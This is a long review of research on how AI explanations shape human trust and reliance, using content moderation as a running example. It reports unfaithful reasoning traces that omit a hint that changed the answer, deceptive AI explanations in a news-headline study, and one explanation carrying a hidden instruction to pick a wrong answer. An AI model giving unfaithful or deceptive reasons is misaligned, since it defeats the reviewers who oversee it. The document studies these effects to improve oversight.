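The same explanation can affect two people differently if one got the result they expected and the other didn't. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, took this idea from an incident in a university course. Students had complained that some teaching assistants graded more harshly than others, and the instructor promised to correct the grades statistically. The promise calmed them, but they became upset again when the instructor published the original grades next to the corrected ones.

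Kizilcec recreated the situation in an online course where learners graded one another's essays. An algorithm adjusted the grades for each grader's bias and accuracy. The 103 learners in the analysis had also graded their own essays, so Kizilcec could tell what they expected. They received their final grade in one of three forms, chosen at random:

- the grade, with a sentence saying that it came from their peers
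- the grade, with an explanation of how the algorithm adjusted for harsh, lenient and inaccurate graders
- the grade and that explanation, along with each peer's original grade and how the algorithm had adjusted it

The learners then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6, and classed learners as disappointed if they received over two points less than they had given themselves.

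| What learners saw | Mean trust, disappointed learners | Mean trust, other learners |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, procedure and original grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Among learners who saw only their grade, those who were disappointed trusted the system much less than the others. Explaining the procedure closed the gap, and adding the original grades reopened it. The gap closed partly because average trust was lower among learners who weren't disappointed, although Kizilcec found no reliable effect of transparency in that group. The samples were small, and each figure in the table is based on an average of about 17 learners.

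Kizilcec suggests two reasons why showing the original grades might have done harm. The grades may have confused people, since learners who saw them reported less understanding than learners who saw only the procedure. Or they may have drawn attention away from the fairness of the procedure and back to the disappointing result. A learner who could see that one peer had graded much lower than the others would also have had something obvious to complain about.

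The experiment measured only trust and did not check whether the disappointed learners deserved better grades. Earlier research had found that such algorithms could make peer grades about 30% more accurate, so some of the distrust may have been misplaced. The explanation of the procedure also told learners for the first time that an algorithm had adjusted their grade, which is a different intervention from explaining a decision.

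Kizilcec argues that people rely on general impressions when they get what they expected, and look for a reason when they don't. The later student drop-out experiment supports this. Spillner and colleagues found that people took about half as long over their final decision when the AI agreed with their first answer as when it disagreed. In one case where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, the explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the participants missed it.

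That habit limits how much a detailed explanation can help a reviewer. Reviewers pay the most attention to detail when they already disagree with the AI. If both mistake the roller-coaster joke for an attack, the reviewer has little reason to read the explanation closely, even if its third sentence would reveal the mistake.

Penn State's *To explain or not?* describes a newer experiment that deliberately varied whether results matched people's expectations. The researchers told 227 single people that a dating site, invented for the study, normally found five "Top Picks" for each user. The site then showed some participants two matches, some five and others ten. Participants could ask for more information about the results before rating their trust in the system.

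In a 2026 study, people who got five matches trusted the system without an explanation. A simple explanation increased trust among those who got ten, while those who got only two needed a more detailed one. The study measured trust and included no wrong decisions for people to detect, since getting two matches may be disappointing without being a mistake.

Detail helped restore trust among disappointed users of the dating site, but the most detailed version had the opposite effect on disappointed learners in Kizilcec's experiment. The kind of detail may explain the difference. Explaining how a system works can make an unwelcome result seem less arbitrary, whereas a list of conflicting grades gives people evidence against the result. The coloured words in the E-meter had both effects to some extent, which may be why they reassured some users and unsettled others.

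Disappointment is a poor guide to error, because people can be disappointed by correct decisions and pleased by wrong ones. This matters more for someone whose post was hidden, who will usually be unhappy with the decision, than for a reviewer with no stake in it. A poster who studies every line of the notice may find a real mistake, but may just as easily find a phrase to resent when the decision was correct.

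### Doubt about posts instead of the AI

An AI's explanations can also make people more skeptical of things other than the AI. In *Beyond AI*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) had 31 people rate the credibility of real social media posts about climate change from −5 to 5. Participants rated three posts without AI support, then three with it, and then three more without it. The support consisted of credibility ratings and explanations beside each post, and chatbots that participants could question.

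The average rating fell from −1.20 to −2.29 when the AI support was available. After the support ended, it rose slightly to −1.98, still significantly lower than at the start. Participants also referred to evidence more often in their written reasons than before, and continued to do so to some extent without the AI.

The participants doubted the posts, and the study did not test whether they became better at spotting the AI's mistakes. When the AI had rated a post as unreliable, participants who lowered their own ratings were agreeing with it. Every post combined a scientific map with a misleading headline, so someone who distrusted everything would have done well. No comparison group rated all nine posts without AI, so it is unclear how much of the change came from practice or from differences between the posts. Liu and colleagues do not treat the increased skepticism as better calibration,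 meaning a closer match between people's doubts and what deserves doubt.

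## How explanations lead people to agree more

Explanations can also make people more likely to agree with an AI. A reviewer who reads the AI's rationale already has a reason to agree, and may see no need to open the thread. In several experiments since 2024, reasons written by language models made people agree with or trust the model more without improving their decisions.

### Why a written reason persuades

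Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily people take something in. People tend to judge a statement as truer when it is easy to read, and they may take good prose as a sign that the writer knows the subject. That is often a reasonable guess with human writers, since someone who doesn't understand a rule will usually explain it badly. The guess is less reliable with language models, which can explain a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one.

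The blog post *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* describes a study of 1,372 people, who accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. The researchers think fluent, confident wording discouraged people from stopping to think. But the quoted figures don't compare fluent answers with clumsy ones, so we can't tell from them how much the wording mattered.

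Explanations can also make people feel that they understand. In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People rated themselves highly, then lowered their ratings after trying to explain step by step how the devices worked. Someone who reads an AI's explanation never has to try this, so nothing corrects their feeling of understanding. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much*, cite work by Eiband and others in which even explanations with no real content could influence trust. In content moderation, such an explanation might be "The system flagged this post because it met the criteria for a flag."

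A third possible cause is anchoring, the tendency of people to stay close to the answer they start with. An argument could also anchor people by directing their attention to one question. After reading that "sissy" demeans gay men, the reviewer may consider whether the word is demeaning, conclude that it is, and never ask who wrote it to whom.

All three causes would make people agree more, so a rise in agreement doesn't show which one caused it. Researchers can reduce anchoring by having people commit to an answer before they see the AI's.

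### When people know something the AI doesn't

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports an experiment in which 752 people played hiring managers. Participants studied ten past hiring decisions and then decided whether to hire each of 40 new candidates. They gave a first answer alone, saw the AI's recommendation, and gave a final answer. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct answer, first or final.

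For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI saw the same two scores, one for education and one for experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a score for personality fit, and Chen and colleagues told them that the AI didn't have it. The formula that generated the correct answers gave personality fit the largest weight, 1.5, compared with 1.2 for experience and 1 for education. Chen and colleagues chose these weights so that the AI would be more accurate than people who lacked the personality score and less accurate than people who had it.

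One group saw only the recommendation, after a spinner with the words "AI is thinking". Another saw a short passage of reasoning first, and a third saw a longer passage with three lines of argument.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, extra score | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra score (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

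Participants in every group followed the AI less once they had the extra score, but the drop was smaller among those who saw reasoning. The agreement rates include candidates on whom the person and the AI agreed from the start, so the reasoning probably changed people's minds in a larger share of real disagreements than the four-point rise suggests.

Agreeing more with the AI was useful in the first half, when it judged candidates better than participants could, and Chen and colleagues report modest gains in accuracy for that half. This makes the last row of the table harder to interpret, because it subtracts first-half accuracy from second-half accuracy. If reasoning raises first-half accuracy, the gain shrinks even when participants decide no worse in the second half.

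The agreement rates allow a rough estimate of the remaining harm, which is real but smaller than the headline figures imply. If the reasoning only ever turned disagreement into agreement, it could have added at most 2 points to first-half accuracy in the extensive group, because agreement rose by only 2 points. The gain from the extra score was 3.2 points smaller than without reasoning, so at least 1.2 of those points would have to come from worse decisions in the second half.

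In one sample of the reasoning, the AI recommended rejecting a candidate who scored 1 for education and 3 for experience because the company had turned down someone with the same experience and much better education. Yet the ten past cases include two people with identical scores for education and experience, only one of whom was hired. Something else must have made the difference there, and it may also explain why the better-educated candidate was rejected. Participants could have spotted this flaw, since Chen and colleagues took them through the same ten cases again with the personality scores added.

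Chen and colleagues argue that anchoring can't explain their results because participants answered before seeing the AI's answer. That addresses anchoring on the answer itself, but participants could still reconsider a candidate using the AI's criteria, weighing precedents about education and experience when they should be thinking about personality.

The passages were also less like real reasoning traces than they looked. The words appeared one by one, as they do in commercial chatbots, but Chen and colleagues had used a language model to rework the original reasoning from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They told the model to give three alternative reasons supporting the final decision in the longer version, and not to include conclusions such as "difficult to decide" in the shorter one. For both versions, they told it to write as if the writer were still working things out.

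Participants therefore read rationales written in the style of a trace. Chen and colleagues say that model reasoning naturally contains inconsistencies and signs of uncertainty, which might have made people more wary. The reworked passages probably contained far fewer of these. The experiment is good evidence about one-sided arguments but weaker evidence about raw traces.

A moderator who recognises the two friends from an earlier case is in much the same position as these participants. The moderator knows the most important fact, that the two people are friends, while the AI has only the post. Even if the moderator knows that the AI never saw the earlier case, its tidy explanation about slurs could still persuade them to agree with it.

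### Reasons for matters of judgement

The hiring task was based on a formula, but *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) studied decisions on which people reasonably differ. The researchers worked with MIT Solve, an organisation that funds social enterprises, and had 228 people screen 48 real applications to its 2024 health competition. Seventy-two of the screeners were staff or reviewers connected to MIT Solve, and most of the others were business students.

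Screeners passed or rejected each application on five criteria. Three were largely factual, such as whether the applicants had built a prototype. The other two were judgements of whether the application was complete and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to send to an outside reviewer. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: alone, with recommendations from GPT-4, or with recommendations and rationales.

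Overall, screeners made the same decision as the AI 54% of the time when they worked without it, 73% of the time with bare recommendations and 75% with rationales. On those figures the rationales hardly mattered. The effect shows up when the decisions are separated by what the AI recommended:

| AI's recommendation | Agreement without seeing the AI | Bare recommendation | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
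| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 59% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Reject on a criterion of judgement | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Rationales added about 12 points when the AI said an application wasn't good enough, the verdict people working alone had disagreed with most. When the AI recommended a pass or pointed to a missing prototype, its verdict was about as persuasive without a rationale as with one. Connected reviewers and students responded similarly.

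A screener can check a claim about a prototype against the application. A claim about quality is harder to test, so a persuasive paragraph can sway the screener more. The rule on slurs in the roller-coaster case raises both kinds of question. Whether the word appears is a fact, but whether one friend demeaned another with it is a judgement, which the rationale would probably influence more.

Time pressure may have contributed. Screeners had a countdown of two and a half minutes for each application, and the AI produced about 200 words of rationale for each criterion. Reading five rationales would take around four minutes, not counting the application itself.

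Lane and colleagues also recorded mouse clicks for most of the screeners. When the AI rejected an application on factual grounds and gave reasons, screeners who clicked more were more likely to override it. They may have been checking the reasons and finding them wrong. But nobody assigned screeners to click more or less, so those who already disagreed may equally have been looking for support. On matters of judgement, more clicking was associated with more rejections among screeners who saw recommendations without reasons. Lane and colleagues suggest that these screeners were looking for the reasons the AI hadn't given, while those who were given reasons didn't need to look.

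Agreeing with a stricter AI isn't necessarily a mistake. Screeners working alone passed 68% of applications, and MIT Solve normally wants to eliminate about half. To find out whether the extra rejections were good ones, the researchers compared screeners' choices with the ratings of outside judges, and their accounts of the result have varied:

- In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, people with bare recommendations picked better applications than people with rationales or people with no AI.
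- In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), which covers 3,002 decisions, both kinds of AI help beat no help, but rationales were no better than bare recommendations.
- Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a newer version in which bare recommendations improved decisions and rationales didn't.

The accounts conflict on whether AI recommendations with rationales are better than no AI. None of them reports that rationales did better than recommendations alone, although rationales made people comply with the AI more. According to Wright, the newer version also found that rationales led screeners to reject many more applications that the expert panel would have advanced. It attributes this to people relying on the text instead of checking for themselves.

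Lane and colleagues found that screeners followed the AI more when its rationales were persuasive and when they were consistent across the five criteria. Consistency is weaker evidence of accuracy here than it would be if five people had assessed the application separately, because one model wrote all five assessments and a single misreading could affect them all.

### How much text it takes

Chen and colleagues were surprised that their brief and extensive passages had the same effect on agreement. If people were weighing the arguments, three good ones should persuade them more than one, and earlier research on persuasion had led the researchers to expect something like this.

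*Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance* (Maehigashi and Yamada, 2025) tested whether the length of an explanation matters. Participants chose between routes with an AI's advice, written in Japanese. In the first experiment, explanations raised both trust and acceptance of the advice, but 300-character explanations raised them no more than 100-character ones. The second experiment added explanations of 50 and 1,000 characters. People accepted advice more often with 300 or 1,000 characters than with 50, but acceptance didn't differ among the 100-, 300- and 1,000-character versions. Length had no effect on trust.

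Maehigashi and Yamada put the threshold at about 100 characters, or roughly 50 English words. That figure is approximate because the clear differences were between the 50-character version and the two longest ones. Choosing a route is partly a matter of taste, so the experiments can't show whether people became more willing to accept bad advice.

Still, a threshold of that size would explain the result of the hiring experiment. The brief version of the sample passage is about 60 words long and the extensive one about three times that, so both are past the point where extra length made a difference. The rationale for the roller-coaster post has only 14 words. If the threshold also applies to moderation, a platform that expanded that rationale to a short paragraph might get more agreement from its reviewers, but a full page would not increase agreement further.

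An explanation can be more persuasive without being longer. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a large experiment in which people made classification decisions with an AI's prediction alone or with explanations that were more or less persuasive. None of the explanations made a meaningful difference to accuracy. In exploratory analyses, the more persuasive ones may have made people slower and worse at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones. That result needs repeating, but if it holds, a warning to be more skeptical wouldn't help people tell the two apart.

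### Full traces and summaries

Fernandes and colleagues used text much closer to what chatbot users see. They gave 559 people ten logical reasoning problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and required them to consult a chatbot at least once for each problem. The chatbot gave one group only its answer, another a summary of its reasoning with the answer, and a third its full reasoning trace followed by a button that revealed the answer.

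The researchers had chosen problems on which the AI got exactly five out of ten right, so anyone who copied all its answers would score five.

| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (out of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

The summaries slightly increased people's trust in the AI, by about a fifth of a point, even though they didn't help people solve more problems. People who saw full traces also trusted the AI more, but they solved fewer problems than either of the other groups.

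The full traces may not have caused those lower scores. OpenAI's GPT-5, which produced the answers and summaries for two of the groups, doesn't show its full reasoning, so Fernandes and colleagues used a different OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, for the third group's traces. Both models scored five on the chosen problems, but one model's mistakes may have looked more convincing. The third group also had to press a button to see the answer. Fernandes and colleagues argue that this should have helped by giving people time to think for themselves, but some may have taken an answer from a long and confusing trace without pressing the button. The comparison between answers and summaries has neither problem, since GPT-5 produced both and neither group had to press a button.

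The low score with full traces is at least close to what people would get by copying the AI's answers. Participants' own accounts also suggest copying. In the full-trace group, 35% said they mainly took their answers from the AI, compared with 28% in the summary group. About 21% of the full-trace group said they worked out their own answer first and then compared it with the AI's reasoning, compared with 29% of the summary group. One in ten people with full traces complained that the text was too long or confusing, and one asked the chatbot to "dumb it down".

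All three groups overestimated how many problems they had solved, by 1.74 with answers only, 1.96 with summaries and 2.44 with full traces. The full-trace group gave the same estimates as the other groups but solved fewer problems, which accounts for all of its larger error.

Fernandes and colleagues think fluency causes the overestimation, because a pleasant exchange makes people feel that they are doing well. Participants who rated the chatbot as more interesting and exciting overestimated themselves more, and once the researchers controlled for these ratings, trust no longer clearly predicted overestimation. But participants rated the chatbot after finishing the problems, so those who thought they had done well may have liked it more for that reason.

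Participants who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their thinking while using the AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others did. A platform might therefore learn very little by asking its moderators whether they read rationales critically.

### Wrong reasons and expert readers

An explanation for a wrong answer has to contain a mistake, so careful readers should have a chance to spot it. Danry and colleagues tested how well people do this with true and false news headlines. Participants judged a headline, saw an AI's verdict with or without an explanation, and judged the headline again. Some explanations were deceptive, meaning the AI argued for a false verdict.

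Deceptive explanations changed people's minds more often than honest ones did. They also raised belief in false headlines and lowered belief in true ones more than a wrong verdict alone did. They were less effective when their logic was invalid. Readers could apparently tell when a conclusion didn't follow, but they couldn't detect an invented fact in a valid argument unless they already knew the fact was false.

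The roller-coaster rationale has the same strength. Its logic is fine, since a post that demeans gay men would break the rule. But whether this post demeans them depends on a friendship that the rationale leaves out.

Vague explanations may win even more agreement. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a study of skin disease diagnosis in which people without medical training trusted language models' explanations whether they were right or wrong, and found vague or generic ones more convincing. A specific explanation makes many claims that a reader might dispute, whereas "the appearance is consistent with this condition" makes almost none. Detailed reasons may have had the opposite effect with the disinformation flags, where people who saw them agreed less.

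Expertise seems to protect some readers from wrong AI advice, which did not mislead the doctors in the same study. Non-experts became more accurate with the AI's help, but largely because they deferred to it, which helps only when the AI is right.

Explanations can also help experts find mistakes. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) studied how the format of a language model's explanation affects physicians' diagnoses. Physicians were 7.2% more accurate with step-by-step explanations than with the model's output alone, and 9.7% more accurate than with a list of alternative diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped physicians find and correct the model's errors. A radiologist can check each step against the scan and years of training, which the people solving law school problems could not do.

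But the connected reviewers in the MIT Solve experiment were experienced too, and rationales swayed them about as much as the students. Expertise may protect people less when they have to judge whether something is good enough and no scan can settle the question. Moderators know their platform's rules well, but many of their hardest cases require this kind of judgment.

### Why close reading may miss the real cause

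Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that readers can't judge faithfulness from the text alone applies to reasoning traces too. To test traces, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should mention it. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic ran this test on two models. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it in about 25% of cases and those of DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

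Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. The test also uses questions that a model can answer without writing down every step. When a problem is too hard for that, the model has to write out its steps, so the trace is more likely to include what influenced the answer.

In the experiments on agreement, there were other ways an explanation could fail to show what caused a decision. In the hiring study, the reasons were selected or written with a second prompt after the AI had decided. In the MIT Solve study, GPT-4 wrote its reasoning first and then gave a percentage for how likely the application was to meet each criterion. The researchers counted anything below 75% as a failure, partly because they wanted to screen out more than half of the applications. An application that GPT-4 put at 70% therefore failed because of the researchers' cutoff, and readers could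 not have learned that from the rationale.

Moderation decisions could have hidden causes of the same sort. Suppose the AI also sees how many users have reported a post, and three reports changed its decision on the roller-coaster joke from "allow" to "flag". The trace might cover only the word "sissy", the friendly tone and the rule on slurs. A reviewer could find every sentence reasonable and never learn about the reports. Opening the thread wouldn't reveal them either, but it would let the reviewer check whether the flag was right.

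## Whether the reader can check the decision

A reviewer can check a flag without knowing what caused it. To judge the roller-coaster post, the reviewer needs to know who the two friends are, how they usually talk to each other and what the rule on slurs allows. Explanations seem to help reviewers tell correct flags from wrong ones mainly when they make this kind of information easier to find. Many explanations instead give an argument for the decision, which doesn't make it easier to check.

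### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as the result of people weighing effort against benefit, often unconsciously. Accepting the AI's answer risks a mistake but takes almost no effort, while checking it takes effort that may bring little reward. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues think many earlier experiments found no benefit because checking the explanations was about as hard as doing the task. For example, someone answering questions about a passage saves little effort by reading an AI's argument about it.

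Five studies with 731 people tested this idea with mazes. Each maze had four exits, only one of which was real. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 mazes, seeing the drawn route didn't clearly change how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In 50 by 50 mazes, where finding the way out by eye is slow, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions. They also chose the right exit more often, so they weren't simply more inclined to reject every suggestion.

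The benefit depended on the explanation's format. Another group got the same route as written directions, such as "left, up, right", which they had to trace through the maze themselves. They overrelied more than people who saw the drawn route, and about as much as people who saw no explanation. In a small follow-up, the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 participants who saw this version accepted a wrong exit.

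People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each solved maze earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. In the last study, participants could give up part of a 100-credit reward to get an explanation. They gave up about 17 credits more for a drawn route in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for written directions.

Mazes make errors unusually easy to see, however. Every wrong route crossed a wall, which anyone can recognise, and one crossed wall is enough to show that the route is wrong. People can compare the drawn route with the maze, so it doesn't matter whether the AI really followed it. The nearest equivalent in content moderation might be a flag for linking to a banned website, with the link shown beside it. Vasconcelos and colleagues say they don't know whether their account extends to decisions such as whether a comment is toxic, which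 may have no agreed answer.

### Laborious decisions and unclear ones

Solving a large maze takes a lot of work, but it always produces a definite answer. Other decisions stay hard however long a person looks at them, because more than one answer is plausible. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) studied decisions like these in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. They showed 200 people short biographies with an AI's prediction of each subject's occupation, and asked them to choose the occupation from five options. About half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against the prediction.

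The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they worked without the AI:

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

Here a is the share of people who gave the most popular answer. If everyone agrees, the difficulty is 0. If 60% agree, it is 0.5. If the answers are spread evenly over the five occupations, a is 0.2 and the difficulty is 1. A case counts as easy when people agree on the answer, even if that answer is wrong.

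The analysis covered 14 biographies that the AI got wrong. People accepted more of its wrong answers on harder biographies. On the easiest ones, people who saw highlights accepted fewer wrong answers than people who didn't. This advantage shrank with difficulty, and on the hardest biographies people who saw highlights accepted slightly more wrong answers.

The evidence for this pattern is fairly weak. The effect of highlights varied significantly with difficulty (p = 0.039), but when the researchers split the biographies into easy, medium and hard, they found no significant difference between the two groups at any level. They also left out the biographies that the AI got right, so the highlights may have helped people recognise mistakes on easy biographies, or may just have made them more doubtful of the AI.

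If the pattern is real, it fits Fok and Weld's theory, cited by Zhang and colleagues, that explanations improve reliance only when they let people verify the answer. The highlights show which words the AI reacted to. A reader who can already tell that a biography describes a surgeon can use them to see what misled the AI, but someone torn between "surgeon" and "physician" can't tell from them whether the AI was right.

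This can be reconciled with the maze studies, where explanations helped only with the hardest task. A large maze is hard because finding a route takes a lot of work, and a drawn route removes that work. But highlighted words don't make an ambiguous biography any clearer. An explanation should help most when a decision takes a lot of work to make but little to check.

Moderation includes both kinds of difficulty. Zhang and colleagues suggest that highlights could help people supervise the AI on large numbers of unambiguous posts. If the system flags a post that quotes a dictionary entry for "sissy", a highlight on the word lets the reviewer clear the flag in a second. On the roller-coaster post, the same highlight barely helps. The friends' message history could help, but it may run to thousands of messages. An explanation that picked out three earlier exchanges in which they call each other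 "sissy" would save the reviewer most of that reading. The reviewer would then know the most important fact about the joke, but would still have to decide whether the rule allows it.

### Evidence without a verdict

Most AI explanations mix material that people can check with an argument for the AI's answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) separated the two. People recruited online judged the accuracy of single sentences written by Google's chatbot. The researchers had 1,918 such sentences and took the majority view of three trained fact-checkers as the right answer.

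They also built an AI fact-checker, which splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out word-for-word quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict.

The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. The researchers wanted the AI to handle the sentences for which its confidence was high, so they focused on the 280 for which it was 62% or lower. The AI was right about only 60.5% of these, so there were many mistakes for people to catch.

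Ten separate groups, with about 72 people in each, judged these sentences. One group had no help from the AI, though its members could search the web. The others saw different parts of the AI's output:

- the search results alone
- the search results with selected quotations
- the verdict alone, or with a confidence score
- the search results, quotations and reasoning, in four versions with or without the verdict and the confidence score
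- two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts

Three of the groups show the main result:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

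(The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy.)

Raters who saw quotations but not the AI's verdict did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict produced the largest gain when the AI was right, but made raters much worse at catching its mistakes.

If we count any disagreement with the AI's verdict as an override, even when the rater hadn't seen the verdict, these figures give a discrimination score (d′) of about 0.85 with no help, 1.18 with quotations and 0.95 with the fuller display. The threshold for overriding (c) was 0.13, 0.23 and 0.60 respectively. So the quotations mainly helped people tell right verdicts from wrong ones, while the reasoning and verdict mainly made them readier to agree.

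A verdict alone also helped when it was right, and the harm when it was wrong was not statistically significant. People did rely too much on the verdict when it came with a confidence score, even though the display described this level of confidence as "low". Repeated warnings that the AI could be wrong or misleading didn't prevent overreliance either.

Raters who saw two opposed arguments were no more likely to be misled by the AI's mistakes than raters without help, but they also did no better when it was right. Their overall accuracy was 64.9%. They had twice as much text to read as any other group, and the researchers hadn't trained the AI to argue for both sides. Many raters may have ignored the arguments. The search results alone made no clear difference either, perhaps because raters still had to find the useful passages.

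Jain and colleagues compared many displays, so the evidence that quotations worked better overall than no help (p = 0.023) is only moderately strong. Quotations also didn't produce significantly higher overall accuracy than the fuller display. The better reason to prefer quotations is the pattern of results across the AI's right and wrong verdicts, since a display that helps only when the AI is right does little for people whose job is to catch its errors.

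The quotations may also have been sound in many of the cases where the verdict was wrong. The AI could have found the right passage but misread it, and the rater could still have read it correctly. If the AI had found misleading passages, showing them without a verdict might have done just as much harm. The researchers say they would need to judge the evidence separately from the verdict to find out.

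The quotations didn't save time either. Every display slowed raters down, and those who saw quotations took much longer per sentence than those without help, possibly because they followed the links. The raters were paid by the hour, so they had little reason to hurry. The quotations seem to have made the raters' time more productive, which isn't quite the saving in effort that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe.

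Money had less effect here than in the mazes. Jain and colleagues offered some raters double pay if at least 80% of their answers were right. Without AI help, these raters did better than the others on the sentences that the AI got wrong (67.1% against 61.4%). But when they saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they overrelied on it as before. Extra effort helps people find the crossed wall in a maze, but it may not help them find an error in a persuasive paragraph.

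### When the raters improve

Jain and colleagues later reran some of the experiments with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice at fact-checking. On the sentences with low AI confidence, raters without help were now right 74.1% of the time, up from 67.3%, and quotations no longer improved accuracy significantly. Accuracy was lower, at 70.0%, when raters saw everything, including the verdict and confidence score. The same display without the confidence score made no significant difference.

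Better raters lose more accuracy by agreeing with a weak adviser. Someone who copied all of the AI's verdicts on these sentences would be right 60.5% of the time, about 7 points below the raters' initial unaided accuracy and nearly 14 points below their unaided accuracy after practice. The raters had probably also become better at finding evidence on the web, so the AI's quotations saved them less work.

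Practice may not explain all of the change. Anyone in the pool could join one or more of the later experiments, so the groups were less separate than before. Weaker raters may also have dropped out.

Moderators who judge posts every day probably have more in common with the practised raters than with the beginners. Quoting the rule on slurs to them may achieve little, because they already know it. Showing them earlier messages between the two friends could still help, because experience can't tell them what those messages say. The AI's accuracy also matters. The fact-checker was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have long surpassed, and a stronger model would make fewer mistakes on the same sentences. People would then have fewer errors to catch, and agreeing with the AI would mislead them less often.

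### Whether people open the evidence

Evidence can help only if people look at it. In an experiment by Kim and others (2025), discussed in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), a language model's explanations could lead people to accept its wrong answers. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the model also listed sources or when its explanation was inconsistent.

Yet participants clicked on a source in only 22% to 28% of cases. Warren and colleagues suspect that the sources' reputation had more effect than their contents. The few people who did click may also account for part of the effect, because the researchers had made sure that the sources were correct. Ordinary chatbots, however, can cite sources that contain errors, and they sometimes invent references.

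An inconsistency is easier to check, like a path that crosses a wall in a maze. If a rationale calls the roller-coaster post friendly in one sentence and hostile in the next, the reviewer can see from the rationale alone that something is wrong. A platform that edits its AI's explanations to make them read well may remove such inconsistencies, and with them the clearest sign of a bad decision.

Warren and colleagues tested what people do when the evidence is easier to reach. They showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, including the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. Each claim came with an AI's verdict, a certainty percentage and two short documents that participants could open with a click on the same page. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of what had made the AI more or less certain,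 and a third saw only the verdict and certainty repeated as a sentence. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

This time, about 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants said the evidence had influenced 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. But explanations partly replaced the evidence. Of the people without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one.

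| | Certainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |

Neither type of explanation significantly changed how often people used the verdicts. People with explanations opened fewer documents and judged the AI about as well (d′ was about 1.0 in all three groups, if "do more research" counts as an override), so the explanations may have saved them some reading. The explanations pointed to particular passages in the documents, so participants could check them against the text. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

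The experiment can't show how much the evidence helped, because every group had it. Participants could also choose more research without penalty, whereas a moderator eventually has to decide. And the researchers had steered people towards the AI. In early trials, they asked whether each claim was true, and people concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit. For some tasks, people who have good evidence may have little use for the AI's verdict.

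Participants also looked for shortcuts in the evidence. Warren and colleagues had removed the sources' names so that people wouldn't judge the documents by reputation. Many participants still tried to guess how reliable the documents were, and some trusted those with statistics more. A misleading document with plenty of numbers might have convinced them.

People who trusted the AI less said they used the evidence more (a correlation of −0.29). They may have turned to the documents because they had little trust in the AI, or they may have lost trust after finding errors there. Warren and colleagues asked about trust only at the end, so the correlation doesn't show which came first.

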